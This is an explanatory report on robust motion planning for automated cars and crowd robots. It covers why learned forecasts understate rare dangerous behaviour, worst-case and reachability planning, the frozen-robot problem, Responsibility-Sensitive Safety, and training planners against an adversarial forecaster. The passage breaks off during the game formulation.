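# Robust planning against rare but risky behaviour of other agents: worst-case forecasting and its costs

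## Why do ordinary forecasts miss rare dangerous behaviour?

Robust planning, in robotics and automated driving, means choosing actions that still turn out tolerably when other people and vehicles do something unusual. A delivery robot on a pavement or an automated car in traffic has to rely on a forecast of what everyone nearby will do in the next few seconds. Forecasts learned from ordinary recordings describe ordinary behaviour well, but they tend to give too little probability to the rare behaviour that causes accidents, such as a cyclist suddenly swerving into the lane. One remedy is to plan against an *adversarial forecaster*, a model designed to predict harmful behaviour within some limit on how implausible the prediction may be. However, guarding against a swerve makes the journey slower or less comfortable when the cyclist doesn't swerve. Most of the research concerns driving and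 robots in crowds, and its theory comes largely from game theory and robust optimisation, the study of decisions made under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

### The usual pipeline

Most systems divide the work between two modules. The *forecaster* uses the recent movements of everyone in the scene, often with a map, to predict where the other agents will go. Its prediction is either a single trajectory or a probability distribution over many. The *planner* uses that forecast to choose the system's own actions. According to *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022), the split is practical because separate modules are easier to maintain, debug and interpret.

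A *cost function* connects the two. It takes one trajectory for the robot and one for the people around it, and returns a number that is very high for a collision and lower for delay, discomfort or straying from the route.

Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, describe the combination that they regard as industry standard. Its first half is a *maximum-likelihood forecaster*. Write x for the context and h for what the other agents then did. Training adjusts the model until the average of log P(h | x) over the recorded data is as high as possible, or in plain words, until the recorded behaviour looks as probable as the model can make it. The other half is a *nominal planner*. For each candidate plan r it multiplies the cost c(r, h) of every possible future by the forecast probability of that future, adds up the products, and picks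 the plan with the lowest sum:

minimise over r: Σ P(h | x) · c(r, h), summed over the futures h

Planning by expected cost can account for rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand collision with a huge cost can dominate the sum, but only if the forecast includes it.

### A car behind a cyclist

Kedia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car driving alongside a cyclist. This report uses a version of that example throughout, with invented costs. The car comes up behind the cyclist and can keep its course and pass close by, move aside and pass with more room, or stay behind. The cyclist veers left with probability p and otherwise stays in his lane.

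| Plan | Cost if he stays in lane | Cost if he veers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Move aside | 1 | 20 | 1 + 19p |
| Stay behind | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column weights the two costs by their probabilities and adds them. For moving aside, this gives 1 · (1 − p) + 20 · p = 1 + 19p.

The *break-even probability* is the value of p above which a more guarded plan has the lower expected cost. Moving aside beats keeping course when 1 + 19p < 100p, which means p is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. Staying behind beats moving aside only when 10 < 1 + 19p, which means p is above 9/19, or about 47%. The car should therefore move aside across the wide range between those two values. A car that always stayed behind would come close to being what roboticists call a frozen robot, one that stops or makes needless detours because every way forward looks unsafe.

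Small forecast errors matter most near the lower threshold. Suppose cyclists actually veer in 2% of such encounters. The average penalty is then 2.00 for keeping course and 1.38 for moving aside. With a forecast of 2%, the planner correctly moves aside, but with a forecast of 1%, it keeps course and hits the cyclist in one encounter in fifty. That error of one percentage point would hardly show in most measures of forecast quality.

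Several things push the forecast down. They are separate faults, and repairing one leaves the others in place.

### Too few veers in the data

If no cyclist veered in 200 recorded encounters, the veer probability that makes this record most likely is exactly zero. A planner that uses this estimate as its forecast keeps course every time.

Two hundred encounters without a veer do not rule out a probability of veering high enough that the car should move aside. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no veer in 200 encounters is (1 − p) to the power of 200, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1.5%. (By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on an event's probability after n trials without it is roughly 3/n, here 3/200.) That bound is above the break-even probability of 1.2%. If the true probability were exactly at break-even, about one in twelve sets of 200 encounters would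 still contain no veer.

More recordings help, but the number needed grows with the severity of the accident. With the costs in the table, 242 clean encounters bring the upper bound below break-even. If a collision has a cost of 1,000 instead of 100, break-even falls to 1 in 981, and the car needs about 2,940 clean encounters to justify keeping course by the same standard.

A real forecaster is usually a neural network that generalises from one scene to another, rather than a count of veers in one kind of encounter, so training on a swerve at a junction may improve its forecasts of swerves elsewhere. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, sorted driving scenes by the situation of the car and the situation of the traffic around it, then held back certain combinations from training. On the unseen combinations, a state-of-the-art forecaster did 5.0% worse in one test setting and 14.7%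 worse in another. These losses are moderate, but they concern new combinations of familiar situations. When the behaviour itself is rare, even a model built for rare cases can fail. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents such a model and reports a case in which a car unexpectedly reversed on a two-way road and the model predicted that it would drive forward.

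The recordings are also a selected sample, because people drive the cars that collect the data and mostly get out of trouble in time. Even the dangerous moments that are recorded nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias and measures its effect on two recent video world models, Vista and GEM. These models forecast by generating the next seconds of camera footage from the current image and the path the car intends to take. The test used 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a real crash involving the filming car. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the other scenes, the models often had the filming car leave its intended path or kept the gap between the vehicles from closing, and in one case a van disappeared.

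Little is uncertain half a second before a crash, so these figures are hard to attribute to ordinary forecasting difficulty. The same preprint introduces a model trained on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos. This model generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. On 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, it generated a false collision in 8%, against 2% for the other two models. These results call for some caution because the researchers judged the videos by eye and the crash scenes came from the same collection as the new model's training footage. The accident videos also may not explain all of the improvement, since the new model was trained with a loss that put extra weight on the parts of the image where other road users are.

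The researchers also tested whether this optimism affects planning. They drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials and asked whether a planner would brake or drive on, based on the generated futures. Once the dummy had started to cross, the futures from Vista led to braking at only 30% of the decision points. Those from the accident-trained model led to braking at all of them, but also to braking too early at 3 of the 30 decision points before the crossing.

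### A training loss with no term for harm

Even with plentiful data, the forecaster can get the probability of the veer wrong, because its training loss weights events by how often they happen, regardless of how much harm they cause.

Say cyclists veer in 2% of encounters and the forecaster puts the figure at 0.5%. The log-likelihood that it gives away per encounter equals the *KL divergence* between the true distribution and its own, a measure in nats of how far one distribution is from another:

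0.02 · ln(0.02 / 0.005) + 0.98 · ln(0.98 / 0.995) ≈ 0.013 nats

That is a tiny amount, equal to what the forecaster would gain by reducing its typical error along one coordinate by 1.3%, if position errors follow a bell curve. Ordinary riding supplies 98% of the examples and many small improvements of this sort, so training tends to devote little of a model's limited capacity to the veer. But the planner keeps its course when the forecast is 0.5%, even though it should move aside.

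The effect is starker in a forecaster that outputs a single trajectory. As Kedia and colleagues point out, engineers typically train driving forecasters on the squared distance between the predicted and recorded motion. The prediction that minimises the average squared distance is the mean of all the recorded motions. If 2% of cyclists swerve 1.5 metres to the left and the rest hold their line, the best single forecast by this measure is that the cyclist will drift 3 centimetres to the left.

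There is a general result behind the example, and Kedia and colleagues use it to argue that likelihood is the wrong target for planning. The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Call it ε, and suppose costs run from 0 to some maximum C_max. Then the expected cost of a given plan under the forecast can differ from its true expected cost by as much as C_max · ε. The worst case arises when all the misplaced probability belongs to an outcome that costs C_max and the forecaster has moved it to an outcome that costs nothing. This is exactly the cyclist's case. The forecaster has shifted 1.5 percentage points from "veers" to "stays in lane", so ε is 0.015, C_max is 100, and the forecast cost of keeping course is 0.5 where the true cost is 2.0. The error is 1.5, which is the full amount that the bound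 allows. (A planner compares plans, and the errors on two plans can point in opposite directions, so the loss from choosing the wrong one can reach 2 · C_max · ε.)

Training that achieves a low KL divergence also limits the total-variation distance ε, but only loosely. By Pinsker's inequality, ε is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.013 nats therefore guarantees only that ε is at most about 0.08, which allows cost errors of up to about 8 in a problem where moving aside costs only 1. To guarantee a cost error below 1, training would have to bring the divergence below 0.0002 nats.

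C_max · ε is only an upper limit, and many forecasts come nowhere near it. A forecaster that is off by a few percentage points on whether the cyclist will ride at 18 or 19 kilometres per hour has the same ε and does no harm. The harm depends on which outcomes the forecaster misjudges, and the training loss doesn't measure that.

### A handful of draws

Finally, suppose the forecaster has the probability right. The planner usually cannot add up the costs of all possible futures, because there are infinitely many, so it draws a limited number at random from the forecast and averages their costs.

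An event with probability p appears at least once among n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand event, that probability is 1.6% with 16 draws and 6.2% with 64. A planner would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the event at least once.

In the cyclist table, a one-in-a-thousand veer is below break-even, so missing it doesn't change which plan is best. If the cost of a collision rises to 5,000, break-even falls to about 1 in 5,000. The possibility of a veer should then determine the plan, but a planner with 16 draws misses it in more than 98% of its decisions. The planner can also go wrong with more common events. With the original costs and a true veer probability of 2%, the 16 draws contain no veer 72% of the time, and in each of those cases the car keeps course.

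The car decides each encounter using only the draws for that encounter, so it can miss the danger to the cyclist even though the sampled costs are correct on average. When a veer appears, it makes up at least one draw in 16, and the planner overestimates the danger. These overestimates offset the underestimates it makes when no veer appears.

Nishimura and colleagues observed the effect in a simulation of a robot driving down a road while a pedestrian crosses, either slowly or quickly. Their comparison planner was already cautious, minimising CVaR, the average cost over a given worst fraction of outcomes, using samples from an ordinary forecaster. Over 500 episodes, its plans had clearly higher collision costs when it used fewer than 16 samples, because so few samples understated the risk and the planner then prioritised holding its speed. In a harder version, where pedestrians walked 25%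 slower than in the training data, the average collision cost was 0.37 with 64 samples and 0.46 with one. The slow and fast walks were equally likely in the introductory scene, and the later experiments kept both kinds of walk. The dangerous behaviour was therefore far more common than one in a thousand, and rarer behaviour would require many more samples.

Drawing more samples takes time, and a moving car has little time to plan. In this experiment, the planner's computation grew in proportion to the number of samples.

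### Lower displacement error, no safer driving

None of these faults need show up in the scores by which researchers usually compare forecasters. The most common is *displacement error*, the distance between the predicted and the recorded position. Averaged over all T time steps it is called ADE, and at the last step alone it is called FDE:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖predicted position − recorded position‖, and FDE = ‖predicted final position − recorded final position‖

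Many forecasters output several trajectories, and the score counts only the one closest to what happened. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives six as the customary number. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes two other measures as standard: the miss rate, which is the share of cases where none of the trajectories ends close enough to the real one, and the negative log-likelihood of what happened.

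Counting the closest of six sounds generous to rare behaviour, since a forecaster could reserve one trajectory for the veer. Whether this pays is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that giving up one of the six in-lane trajectories adds 5 centimetres to the error when the cyclist stays in lane, and that having the veer among the six saves 1.5 metres when he veers. With veers at 2%, the forecaster loses 4.9 centimetres on average and gains 3.0. Its score improves if it drops the veer. (The centimetres are invented, but the pull is the same whenever the behaviour is rare enough.)

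Displacement error also treats all directions alike. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) give an example in which a vehicle meets another head-on, and two forecasts of the oncoming vehicle have identical errors (an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15). One forecast has the oncoming vehicle veer into the first vehicle's path, and the other has it steer away. To tell the forecasts apart, Ivanovic and Pavone learned a planning cost function from example drives and computed how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the predicted positions. The sensitivity was 0.90 when the vehicle was predicted to veer in and 0.21 when it was predicted to steer away. They propose weighting each agent's displacement error by this sensitivity, so that mistakes about agents that affect the plan count for more.

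They then applied the idea to Trajectron++, a leading forecaster of the time, on nuScenes, a large set of urban driving recordings. Trajectron++'s most likely predictions were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. This counts against the suspicion that forecasters do well only where it makes no difference. But nuScenes consists almost entirely of uneventful driving, and a vehicle can matter a great deal to the plan while behaving normally.

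An earlier form of this approach appears in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020), which evaluates object detectors, the programs that find cars and people in sensor data. Philion, Kar and Fidler ran a learned planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, then measured the detector's error as the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions over the car's future positions. In scenes where this score and the standard scores disagreed, people sided with the planner-based score 79% of the time. However, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) explains that the same detections can receive a different score when the planner changes, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. Ivanovic and Pavone use a learned cost function for this reason.

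A more direct check is to measure how well a car drives when it uses the forecasts. Tran and colleagues ran eight forecasters in a traffic simulator, each with two different planners, and scored the driving on safety, efficiency and comfort combined. They found no significant correlation between this score and the ADE that the same forecasters had achieved on a fixed dataset. The main reason was that recorded road users don't react to the car. In the simulator, a different forecast leads to different driving, other road users respond to it, and the forecaster soon faces situations that the dataset never contained. When Tran and colleagues measured ADE inside the simulator instead, it correlated strongly with driving performance. Computing time also mattered. With the simulator running at full speed, the car drove better with a forecaster that assumes constant velocity and takes a thousandth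 of a second than with any learned model in the test. The experiment measured general driving quality in 50 scenarios per forecaster, which is too few to say much about rare events, but it gives reason to doubt that a lower ADE on a fixed dataset means better driving.

Two 2026 papers measured planners' displacement, the distance between the planned path and the path a human drove, and found that lower displacement did not always mean safer driving. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path than plans from drives that reached the end, with median distances of 1.2 and 2.0 metres. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three planners on 151 unusual scenes. Human reviewers judged whether each plan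 added a threat, meaning some unsafe behaviour that the expert driver's path did not have. The planner with the lowest displacement error, 2.44 metres, added a threat in 65% of the scenes, and the one with the highest, 2.62 metres, in 51%. Three planners and a spread of 18 centimetres are too little evidence to show that accuracy makes planners dangerous. Within a single planner's plans, larger displacement did go with more threats, and the link weakened only when Sun and colleagues compared one planner with another, as a leaderboard does.

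## Why not guard against everything that could happen?

A planner can avoid the trouble with forecast probabilities by ignoring them. *Worst-case planning* chooses the plan with the lowest maximum cost across every future the other agents could physically bring about.

For the car behind the cyclist, the highest possible cost is 100 for keeping course, 20 for moving aside and 10 for staying behind. The car therefore stays behind. The probability of a veer does not affect this choice, which is the same whether one cyclist in ten veers or one in ten million. If cyclists veer in 2% of encounters, staying behind costs 10 every time, while moving aside would cost 1.38 on average.

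### Avoiding every position an agent could reach

To apply this to real movement, a planner needs to know what is physically possible. The usual answer is the *forward reachable set*, which contains every state an agent could be in at a given future time, given its physical limits. The planner computes one set for each future moment and looks for a path that stays outside all of them.

If a pedestrian walks at a fixed speed and can turn instantly in any direction, then after t seconds she can be anywhere within a circle whose radius is her speed times t. At 1.4 metres per second, the circle covers about 6 square metres after one second and 55 after three. A planner that guards against every position she could reach must therefore avoid nine times as much ground when it looks three times as far ahead.

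Bicycles and cars can't turn on the spot, so their reachable sets have more complicated shapes. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method for computing them, and Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, set out how it works for people. It starts with a function V that is negative inside the set of states where the person could be now, zero on the edge and positive outside. It then solves this equation forwards in time:

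∂V/∂τ + max over u of [∇V · f(z, u)] = 0

Here z is the person's state, u is an action, and f gives the rate at which the state changes under that action. On the edge of the set, the gradient ∇V points outwards, so the maximum is attained by the action that carries the person outwards fastest, and the edge moves out at that speed. At any later time τ, the reachable set is the region where V is zero or less. For the pedestrian above, the fastest outward speed is the same in every direction, which gives the growing circle.

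Suppose the cyclist can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. He can then move 1 metre sideways in one second and 4 metres in two. A car that needs two seconds to pass him would have to leave more than 4 metres clear, which is wider than a typical lane. On most roads, this rules out both ways of passing.

The method is attractive because, as long as the physical limits are right, a plan that stays outside the reachable sets can't lead to a collision, no matter how strangely anyone behaves. It also requires no data on how often people behave strangely. But Bansal and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as overly conservative and say they greatly reduce a robot's efficiency in practice.

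On a busy road, it may be impossible to guarantee safety against everything other drivers could do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. Any of those cars could swerve into it, and it could do nothing to prevent this. Every road with more than two lanes produces this situation, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked.

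### The frozen robot

Robots that move among pedestrians have similar trouble in crowds. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) gave the usual definition of the frozen robot problem, in which a robot freezes in place once its surroundings become complex enough.

The obvious explanation is uncertainty in the forecast. A simple forecaster assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity, plus some random acceleration at every step. Without new measurements to correct it, the forecast spreads further with each step, until the regions where people might be fill all the gaps between people. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls this the uncertainty explosion. Several research groups tried to contain it by modelling individual movement more accurately or by limiting how far the forecast could spread.

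According to Trautman and Krause, uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, gives the argument in full. Suppose that the robot knows exactly where each of n people will walk. The cost of a plan r is then

c(r, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

with every path h fixed in advance. The room stays the same size, so each additional person takes up some of the space that was free. The cheapest available plan gets more expensive as n grows, and in a dense enough crowd there is no free path left. Adding uncertainty back in only makes things worse, because the forecast then spreads each person over more of the room.

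Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can completely block a corridor if their paths are fixed. In practice, they would make room for someone coming the other way. Trautman shows an example from recordings of pedestrians in which a group walking side by side opens up as a person approaches.

So the "perfect" forecast in this argument is perfect only for a crowd that never reacts to the robot, and Trautman blames that assumption for freezing. Planning against full reachable sets takes the assumption further, because the robot must allow for every step a person might take towards it while ignoring the likelihood that she will step aside.

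Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. He rejects assuming that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, because that would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous. The method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. For each pair at each time step, it multiplies the joint probability by a factor that is close to 1 when the two are far apart and drops to between 0.01 and 0.1 when they are in the same place. This makes near-collisions improbable, so in the most probable joint future everyone usually adjusts a little. The robot follows its own part of that future and recalculates about ten times a second. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations eventually outweigh the assumption that she will cooperate, and the robot goes around her.

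Trautman tested this in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In each of 488 runs, the robot had to cross 6 metres of lunchtime crowd at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Trautman followed the robot and stopped it whenever it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision seemed imminent. He counted those runs as unsafe.

| Planner | Models cooperation? | Runs | Unsafe runs |
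|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative, detailed forecast of each person | No | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, simple forecast of each person | Yes | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, detailed forecast of each person | Yes | 108 | 19% |

The middle row is the most useful for the diagnosis because its planner forecast individual people more crudely than the non-cooperative planner did, yet had less than half the rate of unsafe runs, as one would expect if the missing cooperation matters more than the quality of the individual forecasts.

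The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above. Because it planned as if no one would make room, it often crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. Its completed runs were reasonably quick, mainly because they were the ones where the crowd happened to leave an opening, so travel times alone would not reveal the problem. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all of the planners in the table usually failed.

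Another planner in the study came closer to literally freezing. It moved in a straight line at the highest speed for which its estimated probability of collision was no more than 30%. When it started in a dense crowd, it barely moved until the crowd thinned, and Trautman recorded no runs with it at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

These results have some limitations. Trautman developed the cooperative planners and decided when to stop the robot, and he acknowledges that having someone walk close behind it probably affected how people reacted. When its way was blocked, the robot stood still with the straight-line planner, but with the detailed cooperative planner it kept turning on the spot to look for a gap, which may have helped people understand what it was doing. None of the planners used full reachable sets. The experiment shows that a robot that ignores cooperation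 can get into trouble even with ordinary forecasts, and reachable sets would have left it even less room.

### Poor performance before the robot stops

Stopping completely is the extreme case. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) point out in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that performance in the dining-hall experiments was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. Few people would call 0.2 a crowd, since each person has 5 square metres of floor. The robot may still be moving at these densities, but it hesitates or takes long detours. They also treat the opposite behaviour, such as merging too quickly into a stream of pedestrians, as a fault.

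They attribute both faults to a wrong estimate of how willing people are to make room, which they call *human-robot pacing mismatch*. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a doorway just wide enough for both from opposite sides.

If the robot first forecasts the pedestrian's path and then plans around it, it predicts that she will walk straight through the middle and gets out of her way unnecessarily. Forecasting both their paths together works better, but can still go wrong if the planner measures her willingness to deviate in open space and assumes it stays the same at the door. In the example, the planner then predicts that she will slow down and dash through ahead of the robot, and it plans an equally abrupt move for the robot. When the forecast accounts for her willingness to deviate changing as she nears the door, both pass through at the same time.

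There is much less evidence for this explanation than for the drop in performance. The doorway is a single computed example, which Sun, Trautman and Murphey call anecdotal, and they didn't test the method on people. The example does suggest that a forecast that includes cooperation must also get the amount right, because a robot will be dangerous if it expects too much cooperation and slow if it expects too little.

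### Leaving out the unlikely actions

Another way to reduce the caution is to keep reachability but include fewer actions in the analysis. Bansal and colleagues do this with a model of how people choose their actions. For example, the model might have a person walking to one of two goals, with her heading varying around the direction of that goal. The robot holds a belief about which goal she is walking to and updates that belief as she moves.

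An ordinary probabilistic forecaster would use this model to work out how likely each future position is. Bansal and colleagues use it only to sort actions into two groups. The allowed actions are

U(z) = {u : P(u | z) ≥ δ}

where z now includes the robot's belief as well as the person's position, and δ is a threshold that the designer picks. The method drops every action below the threshold and treats all the others as equally possible. It then computes the reachable set as before. As the imagined person moves, the imagined belief changes with her, and so do the actions that the method allows next.

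The advantage is that the probabilities only have to be roughly right. In one test, the robot's model included two possible goals for the person, but she walked towards a point halfway between them. With an ordinary probabilistic forecaster, the robot gave too little weight to the space straight ahead of her, and the two collided in simulation. The narrowed reachable set included that space because walking straight ahead was likely enough to pass the threshold, so the robot kept clear. Bansal and colleagues then got similar results with a small wheeled robot and a human participant. They report these tests as demonstrations, without collision rates over many trials.

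The guarantee is weaker than before. Full reachability protects against anything the person is physically able to do. The narrowed version protects only against sequences of allowed actions, and only under a condition on the robot's belief. Every action that is likely enough given the person's true goal must also be likely enough given what the robot currently believes:

if P(u | x, true goal) ≥ δ, then P(u | z) ≥ δ

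This method can exclude behaviour that the robot considers plausible. Bansal and colleagues model a person's heading as a bell curve around the goal direction, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Suppose that the goals lie 45 degrees to her left and right, and that the robot is 80% sure she is going left. The probability density of her heading straight for the right-hand goal is then about 0.16 per radian. The robot therefore guards against this heading if δ is 0.1 but ignores it if δ is 0.2, even though it assigns a 20% chance to her going right. The forecast also becomes more confident as it runs, because it counts every imagined step to the left as further evidence for the left-hand goal.

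If the learned model gives the cyclist's veer too little probability, for any of the reasons that ordinary forecasts understate rare behaviour, such a threshold can remove the veer, and the planner then treats it as impossible. Lowering the threshold to bring the veer back also brings back every other action that is about as unlikely.

### A worst case limited to reasonable behaviour

The threshold can also come from explicit rules instead of a learned model. Human drivers prepare for only some of other people's mistakes, and the law requires only reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned this idea into formal rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

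They wanted rules that someone could check by proof, partly because statistics alone can't easily show that a car is safe. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society would want an automated car to be a thousand times safer. Confirming such a rate by driving would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

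RSS formalises five principles. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The aim is a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, though it may still be in an accident that someone else causes.

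Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rules to allow normal driving. They give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would need to adjust their speed. In most places, this car would hold up traffic. Like the robot in the dining hall, it wrongly assumes that nobody will make room.

### How far behind should a car stay?

The rule against hitting someone from behind shows how RSS works. It sets how much distance a car needs from the one ahead in its lane in case that car suddenly brakes.

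The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at speed v_f. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b.

- While it responds, the rear car travels v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a · ρ.
- While it brakes, it travels another (v_r + a · ρ)² / 2b.
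- The front car travels v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference:

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. When the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear car, comparing their stopping points is enough. If the front car starts out faster, the gap may grow at first, but once the rear car becomes the faster one, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

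In an illustrative case, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 21 metres before braking and 60.5 metres while braking, or 81.5 metres in total. If the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 56.5 metres. If it can brake at only 4, it stops in 50 metres, and a gap of 31.5 metres is enough.

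This greatly affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the number of cars that pass a given point in an hour is 3,600 · 20 / (d_min + 5).

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | about 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | about 1,170 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | about 830 |

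Preparing for the car ahead to brake at 8 instead of 4 reduces the lane's capacity by about two fifths. In the last row, the rear car has to act as if the car ahead could stop instantly at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this limit to show why the worst case needs a bound. Without one, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle in front of it as stationary.

Too mild an assumption about the front car's braking can instead lead to a collision. Suppose the rear car keeps the 31.5-metre gap and the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4, as the formula allows, it hits the stopped car at about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres per hour).

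The formula contains no probabilities. If the limit is 8 metres per second squared, the formula includes braking at 7.9, even if it almost never happens, and excludes braking at 8.1. The limit is a cutoff, like the threshold δ in the narrowed reachable set. Someone would similarly have to decide whether a sudden veer by the cyclist is a reasonable mistake. The car must leave room for it every time if it is, and may pass close by otherwise.

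### What the proofs cover

RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too small. During its response time, the car may accelerate at up to *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The argument then repeats from that point.

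A car can apply the rule separately to each vehicle around it and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, without analysing the whole scene. This works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of an extra rule that would make a car speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind. If the vehicle ahead were braking at the same time, one rule would require the car to slow down and the other would require it to speed up.

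*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked part of this by computer. It models RSS formally in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proves that the model avoids collisions along the direction of travel. The proof also applies to executable code derived from the model, so the code can be used to test in simulation whether cars behave as the model requires. A machine-checked proof makes mathematical errors much less likely, but it can't establish that real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

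The guarantee therefore depends on the parameters. If the car in front brakes harder than B or rolls backwards, the proof no longer applies. The assumptions are stronger for two cars driving towards each other, because the safe distance depends on both braking. A full reachable set would include cases where the oncoming driver keeps accelerating. RSS avoids some of the excess caution of worst-case planning by assuming this cooperation.

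### Who decides what is reasonable?

A following car can't determine how hard the car in front can brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values used in planning, with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. Manufacturers would otherwise face an awkward choice, because assuming weaker braking makes the ride more pleasant but creates a danger that appears only in rare emergencies.

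The closest thing to a common set of assumptions is IEEE 2846, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its working group says the 2022 version defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. These assumptions bound the worst case, as RSS does, but they apply to safety models in general.

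A standard of this kind still needs values for its assumptions. IEEE (2024) addresses this in a companion document, IEEE 3321, which covers ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check them against how the safety model then behaves. The document is a recommended practice, and the working group notes that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

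The standard is still in force. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer.

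## How is a planner trained against an adversarial forecaster?

Under RSS, regulators and engineers decide which mistakes by other road users a car must prepare for. Kedia and colleagues instead try to learn this from recordings of people who handle such situations well. They train the forecaster and the planner together, as opponents in a game. The forecaster learns to predict behaviour that would make the planner do worse than the person in the recording, while the planner learns to choose plans that do at least as well as that person whatever the forecaster predicts.

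### Caution in the recordings

Kedia and colleagues start from the observation that drivers leave their lane to give a cyclist room, even when this takes them into the oncoming lane. The cyclist usually doesn't veer, so moving aside makes sense only as a precaution against the possibility of a veer.

Two hundred recordings in which no cyclist veers can therefore still contain evidence about veering, because they show how the drivers prepared for it. A maximum-likelihood forecaster learns only from the cyclist's path, but Kedia and colleagues also use the driver's. They call this driver the *demonstrator* and look for forecasts under which the demonstrator's plan is a sensible choice.

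The idea comes from *inverse optimal control*, which searches for a cost function that would explain recorded behaviour. Here the designer already has the cost function and searches for a forecast instead. The search works in much the same way, because each forecast gives every plan an expected cost.

In the cyclist example, moving aside has the lowest expected cost for any veer probability from 1/81 to 9/19, so recordings of the driver moving aside can't show where in that range the real probability lies. It may even lie below the range if the driver assigns a collision a higher cost than the one in the table. A forecast that explains the driver's caution is therefore a poor estimate of how often cyclists veer, although it may still produce the right plan.

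### The game

Let x be the situation, h what the other people did in the recording, and d the demonstrator's plan. The planner produces its own plan r. The forecaster has a probability distribution Q over what the others might do, and ĥ is a future drawn from it. With P for the distribution of real behaviour, Kedia and colleagues define the game as

max over Q, min over the planner: average of [c(r, ĥ) − c(d, ĥ)]

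subject to: average of KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ δ

The expression in brackets is the planner's *regret*, or how much more its plan costs than the demonstrator's plan when both face the same forecast future. The forecaster tries to raise the regret and the planner tries to lower it, which makes this a zero-sum game.

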